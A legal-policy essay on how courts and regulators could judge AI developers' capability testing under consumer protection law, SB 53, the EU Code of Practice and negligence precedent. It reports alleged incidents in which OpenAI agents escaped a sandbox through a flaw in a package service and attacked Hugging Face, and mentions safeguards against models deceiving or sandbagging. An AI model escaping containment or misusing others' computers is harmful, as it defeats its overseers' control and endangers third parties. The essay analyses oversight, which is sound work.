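All the readings so far require a court to decide how good a test should have been. Consumer protection law can sometimes avoid that, because it holds a company to what it says it does. If a developer tells the public that it fine-tunes every model before testing it for hacking ability, a judge only has to find out whether it did, without determining what the state of the art was or how other developers test.

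### Deception and unfairness

Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under the FTC's 1983 policy, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and if it is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead. If a company addresses a specialist audience, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that audience would understand the claim. A sentence acceptable in a technical report for security engineers could therefore be deceptive in a launch announcement.

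Twitter told users it needed their phone numbers and email addresses to secure their accounts, and more than 140 million people supplied them between 2013 and 2019. It also used those details to help advertisers target them. In 2022 it agreed to pay a $150 million penalty. Twitter had disclosed only one of its two purposes, so nobody had to decide how well a social network should protect phone numbers. But the FTC could seek a penalty only because the company was already bound by a 2011 order over earlier security failures. For a first deception, the FTC usually obtains only an order about future conduct.

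A practice is unfair, regardless of what the company said, if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

The FTC alleged both deception and unfairness against Equifax, a credit reporting company that lost data on about 147 million people in 2017. A government alert that March had warned of a critical software flaw. Equifax's security team ordered staff to fix it within 48 hours, but nobody checked that they had, and one database stayed vulnerable for months. Equifax's privacy policy claimed at the time that the company used "reasonable" safeguards. In 2019 Equifax settled with the FTC, another federal agency and most states for at least $575 million.

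Equifax's policy promised "reasonable" safeguards, a term as open-ended as "state of the art", so the FTC had to judge the company's security before it could call the policy deceptive. A company's own words simplify a case against it only if they are specific.

### What companies say about themselves

California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) covers "unlawful" practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, so a court can treat a breach of almost any other law as a breach of the UCL. To prove that a statement is fraudulent, the state only has to show that it is likely to deceive members of the public, not that anyone relied on it. Unlike the FTC, the state can seek a penalty for a first violation, up to $2,500 per violation. That amount is trivial for an AI company, but each misleading communication can count as a separate violation. When California sued Johnson & Johnson over its marketing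 of pelvic mesh implants, penalties of $1,250 per violation came to about $302 million after an appeal in 2022.

The law applies well beyond advertisements. In the 1990s Nike answered criticism of its Asian suppliers with press releases and letters to newspapers and universities. It said, among other things, that factory workers earned at least the local minimum wage and were safe from physical abuse. Marc Kasky, a Californian activist, sued, alleging that such claims were false. Nike argued that it was taking part in a public debate, which the First Amendment protects even when a speaker gets some facts wrong.

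In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002) the California Supreme Court disagreed by four to three. It held that Nike's statements were commercial speech because they were factual claims about its own operations, made to potential customers to sell its products. The Constitution does not protect misleading commercial speech. The judges did not decide whether Nike's claims were true. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but dismissed it without a ruling, and Nike settled in 2003 for $1.5 million.

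A blog post about how a developer tests its models could fall under the UCL for the same reason. The developer would have a better First Amendment argument for a general forecast about AI risk than for a claim that it had spent a month testing a particular model.

Safety statements are often opinions, such as "we believe this model poses little risk". In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court explained when an opinion can mislead. Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, told investors before a share sale that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug makers, and pension funds that had bought the shares sued the company.

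The judges held that a sincere opinion is not false just because it turns out to be wrong. It can still mislead if the company leaves out facts about how it formed the opinion, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. One of their examples was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. But the judges also said that a company does not have to disclose every fact against its opinion, because investors know that an opinion may rest on conflicting evidence.

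*Omnicare* is a securities case and applies to the UCL only by analogy, but its reasoning fits capability tests well. A developer that calls a model low-risk implies that it ran a test capable of finding the risk. If it knew the test could not find the risk and did not say so, its opinion would be misleading even if sincere.

### SB 53 and an early complaint

A voluntary safety framework is a public statement, so a developer that ignores its own framework may be deceiving people. Under ordinary consumer law, someone would have to show that the framework was likely to mislead the public. Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek a penalty against a large developer for breaching its framework without showing this, even if few people have read the framework.

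The law bans false or misleading statements, but legislators added a good-faith exception during the bill's passage to narrow that ban, according to the California Assembly. The exception covers statements but not broken promises. Developers can also redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish. California requires them to describe and justify each redaction and keep the full text for five years, so it should still exist if an investigator asks for it.

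The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 little more than a month after the law took effect. The dispute, which Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required special safeguards for such models, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

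OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, but called the framework's wording "ambiguous". It had said in its safety report on the model that the safeguards were needed only if high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed the model lacked that ability. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

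Judges often interpret ambiguous documents, so they could manage that part of the dispute. OpenAI's defence also relied on a test result, which would be harder to assess. OpenAI had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it used substitute tests and the judgment of its own experts. The Midas Project doubted the result because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. A court might have to decide whether the substitute tests were good enough before it could say whether OpenAI had kept its word. Holding developers to their promises therefore does not avoid disputes about testing when those promises depend on test results.

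OpenAI was more cautious about cybersecurity itself. It said in its report on GPT-5.3-Codex that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model had reached the high level, but it treated the model as though it had. When a developer does this, keeping its promise depends less on how good its test is.

### *People v. OpenAI*

California's lawsuit of 16 November 2026 tests this view on a larger scale. The first page of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the UCL and public nuisance law, not SB 53. No court has ruled on the complaint's allegations.

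According to the complaint, OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) strong enough to contain them. The state alleges that OpenAI did not follow its own internal policies and continued experiments despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. In the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI allegedly ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' computers. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later.

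The state also says OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's account of the complaint. In August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) had already criticised OpenAI in a multistate letter for failing to confirm that the testing environment it had called "secure and isolated" was secure or isolated.

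OpenAI also made some promises directly to California. Bonta cleared its corporate restructuring in 2025 under a binding agreement that included security commitments, such as an internal committee to review each model's safety, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays reporting by Politico. If OpenAI broke such a commitment, California could probably enforce it regardless of what consumers understood.

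The nuisance claim does not depend on what OpenAI said. A public nuisance is an interference with a right that a community shares, and the state argues that OpenAI's experiments endanger anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer. This fills a gap in deception law, since the victim of a cyberattack may never have read the developer's statements. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally* describes how Florida combined the same kinds of claim when it sued OpenAI over alleged harms from ChatGPT.

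California wants the court to order the two defendants to stop the alleged practices, end the nuisance, pay restitution, and surrender any resulting profits. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each of its UCL violations. Four hundred such penalties would equal the $1 million that SB 53 allows for one serious violation.

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, as saying that the lawsuit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He added that OpenAI has since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. Those steps could influence what a judge orders, but they do not rebut the deception claim. If OpenAI told people its tests were secure when they were not, it hardly matters that other companies had the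 same trouble. OpenAI could more usefully argue that no reasonable reader took "secure" to mean that escape was impossible.

### The nonprofits' lawsuit

Four days earlier, four nonprofit groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in the same court, also under the UCL. The groups are Public Citizen, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI, according to Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that they want a judge to freeze development of the most advanced models, and that the practices they call unlawful include building AI that improves itself. These too are only allegations, and no defendant had responded by 13 November.

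California quotes OpenAI's reassurances, while the nonprofits quote executives' warnings. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* cites Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly". A developer that says its models are safe therefore risks a deception claim, while calling them dangerous gives plaintiffs evidence that it knew of the danger. Its safest legal course would be to describe particular precautions and then take them.

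The complaint also quotes the registration statement for Anthropic's share sale, which warns that the insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. *Omnicare* could apply directly to any opinion in that document about testing.

Unlike the attorney general, the nonprofits must show that the practice caused them to lose money or property, a requirement that has applied to private plaintiffs under the UCL since 2004. In 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting staff time to counter a practice that threatens its mission, so the nonprofits may be able to meet it. But a freeze would go far beyond making developers do what they said, so the suit offers little support for this view even if it succeeds.

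### Eliciting and containing

Both lawsuits concern how developers contained their models, not whether their tests elicited enough of the models' capabilities. In OpenAI's July evaluation, a step that makes elicitation more thorough also caused part of the danger. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the company switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks, because it wanted to measure their hacking ability accurately. The models' sandbox was connected to the internet only indirectly, through an internal service that fetched software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access.

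California's complaint treats the removal of safeguards as a source of danger, alleging that OpenAI "deliberately omits or removes these protections" in experiments and training. But the EU Code of Practice calls for evaluators to have the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. If a developer removes safeguards to follow the Code, a state prosecutor could cite that decision against it.

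A developer can meet both demands by removing the filters and compensating with a stronger sandbox and closer monitoring. The state objects that OpenAI ran dangerous models in a "flawed and exploitable testing environment" without proper oversight.

Isolating the model during testing is expensive and can weaken the test. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes OpenAI as saying that tighter security for training and evaluation had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Isolation also takes computing power that testers need for elicitation. If customers will give the model internet access, a test without it may understate what the model can do. A simulated network may solve this, but somebody has to build a realistic one.

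A court judging a weak test should therefore find out whether the developer held back for safety. If the developer left out fine-tuning because its sandbox could not yet contain a model more capable of hacking, that is a better reason than saving $400,000. It is still a poor reason to release the model, since the developer can wait until the sandbox is ready. OpenAI paused some internal work on a later model, Astra, until it had stronger security controls.

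Reporting rules can also discourage thorough elicitation. KQED notes that SB 53's duty to report incidents excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Some exclusion is sensible, because otherwise a test that provoked bad behaviour could become a reportable incident, giving developers a reason to provoke less of it. But once a model attacks another company, the fact that the incident began in a test does not justify withholding it.

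### Will developers promise less?

This view is strongest when the developer has made a specific promise about its testing method. Because the developer wrote the promise, it can't complain that a judge invented the standard afterwards, and no expert has to testify about the state of research at the time. Outsiders can also check compliance, as the Midas Project did when it based its complaint mainly on OpenAI's published documents. The view also fits SB 53, which lets each developer set its own level of testing.

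The obvious objection is that companies will respond by promising less or writing more vaguely. After *Kasky*, Nike similarly decided not to publish its corporate responsibility report for 2002. A developer with a detailed framework has made more promises that it could break than one with a vague framework, so the companies that planned the most careful tests may face the most legal risk.

AI developers have retreated from some commitments. OpenAI's 2023 framework called for tests on versions of a model fine-tuned for particular kinds of misuse. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that the April 2025 revision required such tests only if the company planned to release the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it. That revision also allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The Future of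 Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends that Anthropic replace qualitative thresholds with numbers and reverse a "walk-back" of its commitments to pause. KQED reports that, according to the same index, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also weakened or abandoned promises to pause.

Legal liability under SB 53 gives a company's lawyers another reason to delete a sentence from its framework, but the law is probably not the main cause of such changes. OpenAI revised its framework five months before the governor signed the law, and developers already have a competitive reason to avoid pausing alone.

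Supporters of this view can point out that SB 53, unlike the law in *Kasky*, doesn't let a large developer stay silent. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that the developer must also update its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Vague wording doesn't always protect a company either, as Equifax found with "reasonable". Business customers may also refuse to rely on a model if its developer won't say how it tested the model.

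These replies show that a developer could lawfully weaken its commitments, though the change would be visible and perhaps embarrassing. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, remarked on "how low the floor SB 53 sets is", since a developer can adopt whatever plan it likes and change it as needed. Under this view, the law can hold a developer to a good standard it has already chosen, but it gives a careless developer no reason to choose one.

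Courts might strike down even the duty to publish. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is challenging another California law under the First Amendment: AB 2013, which requires developers to summarise their training data. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear an appeals court ruling could also undermine other transparency laws. *Kasky* would not settle whether a state can compel disclosure, because Nike made its statements voluntarily. If SB 53's publication duties were struck down, courts could still act on misleading voluntary statements, but a developer could avoid most of that risk by saying nothing.

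### The alarm level of 30

Suppose the hypothetical developer published its alarm level in a framework under SB 53, promising that if a model completed 30 of the 60 tasks, it would strengthen its safeguards or withhold the model. Whether it kept that promise depends on the exact wording.

| What the framework promised | Did the developer keep its promise in March? |
|---|---|
| To act if the model scores 30 in the developer's own test | Yes, because it scored 12 |
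| To act if the model is able to solve 30 tasks | Probably not, because it could solve 36 with the January method |
| To fine-tune the model before testing it | No |
| To use state-of-the-art elicitation | It depends on what the phrase means |

The first two promises look almost the same, but the second guarantees a result that no test can ensure. A judge would hesitate to read an ambiguous sentence as such a guarantee. The last promise would require the judge to interpret "state of the art", the phrase this view was meant to avoid. A developer may make that promise simply by signing the EU Code and telling its customers so. A California court could then have to interpret the phrase even though SB 53 never uses it.

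The alarm level also limits what the developer can say later. It can hardly argue that a result of 36 tasks is harmless after treating 30 as dangerous. If it kept telling the public after September that the model was below its alarm level, the good-faith exception would not protect it. But SB 53 did not require it to choose 30. If it had chosen 45, even the July method's result of 41 would not have triggered its promise.

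What the developer published in March also matters. If it reported that the model posed little risk of carrying out cyberattacks but left out that the team had done no fine-tuning, a judge following *Omnicare* could find the omission misleading. If it instead reported that the team had used only prompts and simple tools for 15 business days, and that fine-tuning might reveal much more, an informed reader would have known how little a score of 12 proved. The developer would then not have violated deception law, because it had been honest about a poor test.

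Unfairness might still apply, because people attacked with the model could not have protected themselves by reading its safety report. A court would have to decide how likely the injury was and whether the benefits of an earlier release and the $400,000 saved outweighed it. The court would again be judging how much testing was enough, and the developer's statements would not help it decide.

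## The view that open-ended words need rules or an official interpreter

The readings so far lead to different results in the invented case. Under product liability law, the January preprint counts against the developer, while a security regulator probably would not count it. A sceptic can say that this was inevitable, since legislators wrote "state of the art" because they had not decided how good a test must be. On this view, a judge cannot find that level in the phrase, and each side can cite whichever body of law suits it, so someone with authority has to set the level by writing rules or officially interpreting the words.

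In the British data protection decisions, the ICO applied the phrase to several companies without defining it, but relied heavily on specific guidance that other bodies had already written, such as the 14-day limit for installing critical updates. The decisions show that an open-ended duty can work once someone has filled in the details, which is close to what the sceptic believes.

The EU's official documents don't settle what "state of the art" means, because they define it differently. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) quotes the definition the Commission gave when it asked Europe's standards bodies to write technical standards for AI. Under that definition, the state of the art is what is "accepted as good practice in technology" and need not include research that is still experimental. The Code of Practice places it at the forefront, beyond best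 practice. A developer would cite the Commission's less demanding definition against a regulator relying on the Code.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, call "state of the art" vague "to the point of being circular". They could not tell whether technical standards are supposed to follow the state of the art or determine it.

### When a rule is worth writing

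Kaplow explains the choice between rules and standards mainly in terms of cost. A rule costs more to write, because someone has to work out its content in advance. A standard costs more to use, because everyone who wants to obey it needs advice on what it means, and a judge then has to work out its content after the event. Rules therefore pay when the same situation recurs often. If a rule costs *a* more to write than a standard and saves *b* each time someone uses it, it is the cheaper choice after *n* uses when

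*n* × *b* > *a*.

AI testing can recur often enough to justify the cost of writing a rule. Only a few companies build the most capable models, and even fewer disputes will reach a court, but developers use the law whenever they plan a test. Suppose ten developers each release three models a year, and a rule on testing costs €3 million more to write than a standard but saves €100,000 in advice and official review for each model. The savings would cover the extra cost in a year.

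But new research may make a rule obsolete within a year. A rule that lasts only six months saves €1.5 million and costs €3 million. A rule that requires one particular fine-tuning method could easily go out of date this quickly. A rule that evaluators must have the version of the model with the fewest safeguards might last four years and save €12 million. So it makes sense to write rules about access, records and staffing first, and to leave the choice of technique to an open-ended standard for longer.

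Kaplow also separates two objections to rules that people often confuse. The first is that a single figure, such as 20 days for every test, will be too long for some models and too short for others. This applies only to simple rules, because a rule can set different periods for different risks. The second is that a more complicated rule takes more work to write and follow. A regulator that has seen few tests may also not know which distinctions matter.

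A court can also turn a standard into something like a rule. Once the AI Office or a judge has explained why one developer's fine-tuning was inadequate, other developers can read the decision. If the AI Office instead settles its concerns in confidential talks, other developers learn nothing, and each has to pay for its own legal advice.

### An order that was too vague to enforce

A US appeals court showed how an open-ended duty can fail in a 2018 case involving LabMD, a cancer-testing laboratory. LabMD's billing manager had a music-sharing program on her computer, against company policy, and was sharing her documents folder through it. For ten months the folder contained a 1,718-page file with personal data on 9,300 people. A security company called Tiversa downloaded the file and tried to sell LabMD its services. LabMD refused, and the next year Tiversa arranged for the FTC to get the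 file.

The FTC's administrative judge dismissed the case because the agency had not proved that anyone was likely to suffer substantial injury. The commissioners overruled him in 2016. They ordered LabMD, which had by then gone out of business, to set up a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal data. The order was to last until at least 2036.

In *Labmd, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n*, Judge Tjoflat assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's negligent security was an unfair practice. The Eleventh Circuit still refused to enforce the FTC's order, because the order required LabMD to meet what the judges called "an indeterminable standard of reasonableness" without prohibiting any specific practice. WilmerHale's *Eleventh Circuit Concludes FTC Data Security Order Unenforceable* (2018) quotes the passage.

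A company that disobeys such an order can face sanctions for contempt of court. *New and improved* describes the judges' worry that LabMD would improve its programme, only for the FTC to return repeatedly with new complaints. Each time, a court would have to choose between experts who disagreed about what was reasonable. FDA Law Blog's *The Eleventh Circuit Avoids Opining on the FTC’s Authority* (2018) quotes the judges' conclusion that "this micromanaging" goes beyond what courts should do when they enforce an injunction.

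The court objected to ordering a company to be reasonable in future on pain of contempt. It did not hold that "reasonable" is too vague to judge what a company has already done, so the ruling helps the sceptic less than it first appears to. Tjoflat suggested that a narrow order, requiring LabMD to make it impossible for employees to install unauthorised programs, might have been easy to enforce.

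The privacy law site TeachPrivacy considers the decision quite narrow and says it ironically encourages the detailed supervision the judges wanted to avoid. The FTC responded to the decision by writing more specific orders.

A regulator could therefore fine an AI developer under an open-ended duty but still need specific wording to order what the developer must do next. An order to "use state-of-the-art elicitation" would invite the same objection as the LabMD order. An order to fine-tune a model on hacking tasks before its next release would be much easier to check. California's lawsuit against OpenAI could raise the same problem, because the state wants a judge to order changes to the company's practices. A California court does not have to follow the Eleventh Circuit, but it would still need to write an order it could enforce.

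### Principles first, rules later

A legislator who cannot yet write good rules can begin with principles and gradually replace them with rules. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, recommended this for the most capable AI models. Developers would first have to follow broad principles, such as keeping risks at an acceptable level. Regulators would supervise them closely, perhaps with officials permanently based in the developers' offices, and build up their own expertise. More specific rules would replace the principles as good practices emerged.

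The proposal treats reporting and elicitation differently. Governments can write specific reporting rules because they already know roughly what information they want from developers. For elicitation, Schuett and colleagues wanted even voluntary standards to stay abstract, because they thought the science was too young and the best techniques differed too much between models. They also thought developers had the strongest staff and private knowledge of what worked on their own systems.

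But they acknowledged that developers have a financial reason to spend too little on safety. They proposed supervision because they thought a regulator could assess a company's practice much more easily than specify a good one. That is true of many safety measures but less clearly true of elicitation. An official can see from a report that a team used no fine-tuning, but may have to run a better test to find out whether competent fine-tuning missed a capability. Running that test takes the same expertise as writing a rule.

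Schuett and colleagues wrote that more rules would be better under certain conditions, such as when adequate safety measures exist and legislators can describe them. They also noted that American nuclear regulation moved in the opposite direction, starting with concrete rules and becoming more flexible later. The regulator could make that change because it had its own experts.

Some of their proposals have since been carried out. The Code of Practice combines a broad duty with fairly specific examples, although Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* finds that it still allows some leeway. The AI Office has inspection powers, and the European Commission has recruited 60 independent experts to a Scientific Panel that advises on evaluation methods, among other things. Britain's AI Security Institute has published a protocol for elicitation, which suggests that a government body can specify at least the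 procedure.

Experts are still some way from agreeing on the content of these duties. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) maps the areas where they have yet to reach a consensus.

### Three ways to get more precise rules

The EU usually makes broad product laws precise through harmonised standards. The Commission asks European standards bodies to write a technical standard. Once the standard is listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a company following it meets the corresponding legal duty. Companies can still comply in other ways.

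That would give AI developers the certainty they lack, but the process is slow. The Commission made its request in 2023, mainly for high-risk systems, which the Act requires to have an "appropriate level of accuracy". In April 2026, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues found in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* that no adopted standard explained what level is appropriate. They expect the eventual standard to describe how to choose and document accuracy measures, but to leave the hard choices to companies and enforcement agencies. Standards bodies usually avoid deciding which errors society should tolerate.

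A number alone would not help much. In one of their examples, a skin cancer app can claim 99.8% accuracy, but melanoma is so rare that an app that always reported healthy skin could score about as well. A rule that a model must fail 80% of hacking tasks would be just as easy to meet, because a developer could write harder tasks or test the model badly.

The Code could have been more precise. The AI Act encourages codes of practice to include key performance indicators where appropriate, and earlier drafts attached such indicators to the Code's measures. The final version dropped them, leaving only a few specific figures, including the 20 business days. Indicators would have given officials a measurable way to check compliance, but a developer can meet a bad indicator without testing well, and revising one means reopening a text that many parties negotiated.

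California's legislature also dropped a provision from SB 53 that would have let the attorney general revise key definitions by regulation. Under the final law, the state's Department of Technology recommends changes each year and the legislature decides whether to adopt them. The dropped provision would have helped California update which developers the law covers, but not how well they have to test. For that, the state would need something closer to the baseline standards it proposed in November 2026.

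### A process among experts

Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026), in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*, take a position between fixed rules and case-by-case judgment. They argue that experts settle the state of the art through a process that includes scholars, civil society and independent specialists as well as providers. A regulator can organise that process and announce its results without writing a permanent rule.

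Because the Code defines best practice by what providers accept, Eder and colleagues argue that a standard "beyond" it must depend on validation by the wider group of experts. Their reading avoids the odd result that a method would stop being the state of the art once every provider had adopted it. Such a method can still qualify, as long as outside experts have confirmed that nothing better is available.

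They propose three criteria for judging a method, which they base on EU legal precedent:

- Availability means that providers can technically adopt the method. The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026), a summary by the organisation that co-wrote the memo, adds that partial disclosure may be enough where full publication would be dangerous.
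- Proportionality means that the method strikes the best balance between effectiveness and burden. If a risk is high or uncertain, precaution can justify a more demanding method even at greater cost.
- Verifiability means that independent experts can check the claims made for the method, which requires clear documentation and reproducible test results.

The second criterion adds cost as a consideration in a duty that does not mention it. Like the British cost test, this criterion could help a developer choose between methods without excusing the developer from the Code's minimum requirements.

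The third criterion is easier to apply to a method than to the conclusion a developer draws from it. Independent researchers can check whether fine-tuning raises a model's score on 60 hacking tasks. *Position* (2026) argues that current methods cannot use a model's behaviour and documentation to verify some broader claims, such as that the model has no hidden objectives. The AI Office could therefore approve a test as the best available and still be unable to confirm that a model is safe.

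The proposed process has three steps. Experts and officials first look for gaps in current methods, for instance after a new risk appears. Anyone, from a provider to a university group, can then develop a method to fill a gap and send the evidence to the AI Office. Finally, the AI Office decides whether the method meets the criteria, with help from the Scientific Panel if necessary, and announces the result. The memo also recommends a register of current methods, with restricted access to sensitive details.

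In Kaplow's terms, each entry in the register would be a small rule that takes fairly little work to write and replace. It would serve every developer until a better method took its place.

### Capture, secrecy, delay and fairness

Companies could lobby an official process. Providers know most about elicitation and can pay for impressive studies, so they could persuade the AI Office to list the methods they already use. The rules for the Scientific Panel offer some protection. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*, members cannot work for a provider during their two-year term, and their declarations of interest are public. But the ban as reported covers only the term, and a specialist who hopes to work for a developer afterwards may hesitate to call its tests inadequate. Allowing anyone to submit evidence would probably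 protect the process better, since a university group could challenge a weak listed method by publishing a stronger one.

Secrecy is a harder problem. A detailed guide to bringing out a model's hacking ability would also help criminals, so the memo proposes restricted access. But it would be unfair to hold a developer to a method it is not allowed to read. Every provider with an Article 55 duty could have access to the register's full details, while the public sees only a short description. Outsiders would then struggle to check the AI Office's choices, so the Scientific Panel's independence would matter more.

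A provider with a better method may also refuse to submit it. If the AI Office learned of the method through an inspection, it would have to protect the company's commercial secrets. It might be able to list the level of performance that testers should reach without explaining how the company reached it. Other providers would then know that their tests were too weak, but not how to improve them.

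Reviewing methods before listing them delays their use. Suppose researchers publish a method in January, another group takes two months to reproduce the results, and the AI Office takes two more to assess them. The method enters the register in May, after developers have released several new models. This is still much faster than adopting a harmonised standard, and the AI Office could shorten the delay by listing a method provisionally. A provisional listing might require developers to consider the method and explain why if they did not use it.

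It would be unfair to punish a developer that finished a careful test in April because of an entry added to the register in May. But the absence of an entry should not be a complete defence, because a developer could then ignore a well-supported paper until the AI Office acted, and would have a reason to delay the office's decision. The register works best as a list of what developers must at least consider, with room to show that a competent team would have known more.

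Some lawyers will also object that the AI Office would both interpret the duty and enforce it. This dual role is common in EU regulation, and the AI Act gives the European Court of Justice full power to review a fine. The court could reject the register's account of the state of the art, though judges with no background in machine learning would probably need a strong reason to do so.

### What a number of days can do

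A small rule inside a broad standard can help before any such process exists. With the Code's figure of 20 business days, a developer knows roughly how much time to plan for, and an official can check the dates without an expert. If a manager wants to release a model after three weeks, the company's testers can point to the figure instead of arguing about what "adequate" means.

The same figure is easy to game, and adding rules closes some loopholes but creates others. A developer could meet the figure by having two people work on a test part-time for 20 days, or by having a team spend the last week repeating prompts that had already failed. It might also stop on the twentieth day because the law seemed to require no more.

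| Possible rule | How a weak test could satisfy it | Would the invented team have met it in March? |
|---|---|---|
| Test for at least 20 business days | Assign too few people, or repeat failed prompts | No, it had 15 |
| Fine-tune the model before relying on a low score | Train it briefly on poor examples | No |
| Spend as much computing time per task as in launch tests | Spend the time on one bad method | The facts do not say |
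| Try every method on an official register | Apply each method carelessly | Only if the register omitted fine-tuning |

The broad standard still covers developers who game the rule in this way, much as Montana can still punish reckless driving below its speed limit. A developer that tested for 20 days with two part-time staff would meet the numerical rule but not the duty to use state-of-the-art elicitation. The rule makes some bad tests easy to identify, so an expert only has to examine the others.

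### The invented team's 15 days

If 20 business days were a binding minimum, the hypothetical developer would have broken the rule, because its team had only 15. Nobody would have to ask what other companies did or how much weight to give the January preprint. At $400,000 a month, five more days would have cost roughly $100,000.

But the team could have complied by spending those days on more prompts and still reported a score close to 12. A different team that fine-tuned the model and found the ability in ten days would have broken the rule. The number of days works better as an example within a standard, because the second team could then easily explain why it stopped early.

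A rule requiring fine-tuning would have been more useful, because the March test didn't include any. Even if ordinary fine-tuning had brought out less capability than the January method, the team would have been more likely to see the score rise and realise that 12 was too low.

Under Eder and colleagues' process, the January method would probably not have been on a register by March. It was available, and the danger could have justified its cost, but the facts include no independent check before the outsiders' retest in September. The rival's secret method would have failed on verifiability unless the rival had submitted it. Fine-tuning in general would very likely have been listed, because researchers had long used it and the Code already names it. The developer would then have had official notice of the step it left out, and could not have blamed the vagueness of "state of the art".

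## At what date the testing is judged

Research on eliciting AI capabilities moves so fast that the state of the art in March may be out of date by July, so a court has to choose a date before it can judge a test. The right date depends on which law applies. Under the 1985 product liability Directive, it is the day of release. Under the 2024 replacement, it is the whole period in which the maker controls the product. Under international law, measures should keep up with knowledge. A data protection regulator usually considers what a company could have known when it acted.

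### Four possible dates

Judging the testing as of the test date is fairest to the testers, who could use only the methods they could find at the time. But a developer could then test early and release late. If the developer in the invented case had finished testing in March and waited until August to release the model, it could hardly justify ignoring a method published in July.

The date of release avoids that problem because it is the last moment at which the developer can withhold the model. An update gives the developer another such moment. If it gives the model a new tool in August, it is again deciding what the public can use.

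The date of the harm suits victims best, because they suffer from the model as it is on that day. But a developer cannot know when that day will come. Judging a developer by what was known on that date is reasonable only if it had a duty to keep checking the model until then.

| Date the court chooses | Published methods that count in the invented case |
|---|---|
| The test or the release, both in March | January |
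| A release postponed to August | January and July |
| An update in August | January and July |
| An attack in October | January and July, and the outsiders' results from September |

The rival's secret method does not appear in the table, because it remains secret on all these dates.

### Invisible cracks

In October 1947 two men went into hospital in Chesterfield for minor operations and came out paralysed from the waist down. Their anaesthetic came in glass ampoules, which the hospital kept in phenol, a disinfectant, so that the needle would not pick up germs from the glass. The anaesthetist, Dr Graham, knew that phenol was dangerous and had checked each ampoule for cracks. But phenol had seeped into two ampoules through cracks too fine to see, and it destroyed nerves in the men's spines. Competent anaesthetists did not generally know that phenol could get in through such cracks. A textbook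 first drew British doctors' attention to the risk in 1951.

In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), the Court of Appeal of England and Wales rejected the men's claims. Lord Justice Denning wrote, "We must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles." He added that a hospital that kept storing ampoules this way after the 1951 warning could not complain if a court found it negligent, even though the same practice had not been negligent in 1947.

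Some other hospitals already dyed their phenol a deep colour, which would have exposed the leak at almost no cost. American publications had also mentioned dyeing. Lord Justice Somervell still did not blame Dr Graham, who had never heard of the precaution. The only British paper anyone could trace on the storage method did not mention dyeing.

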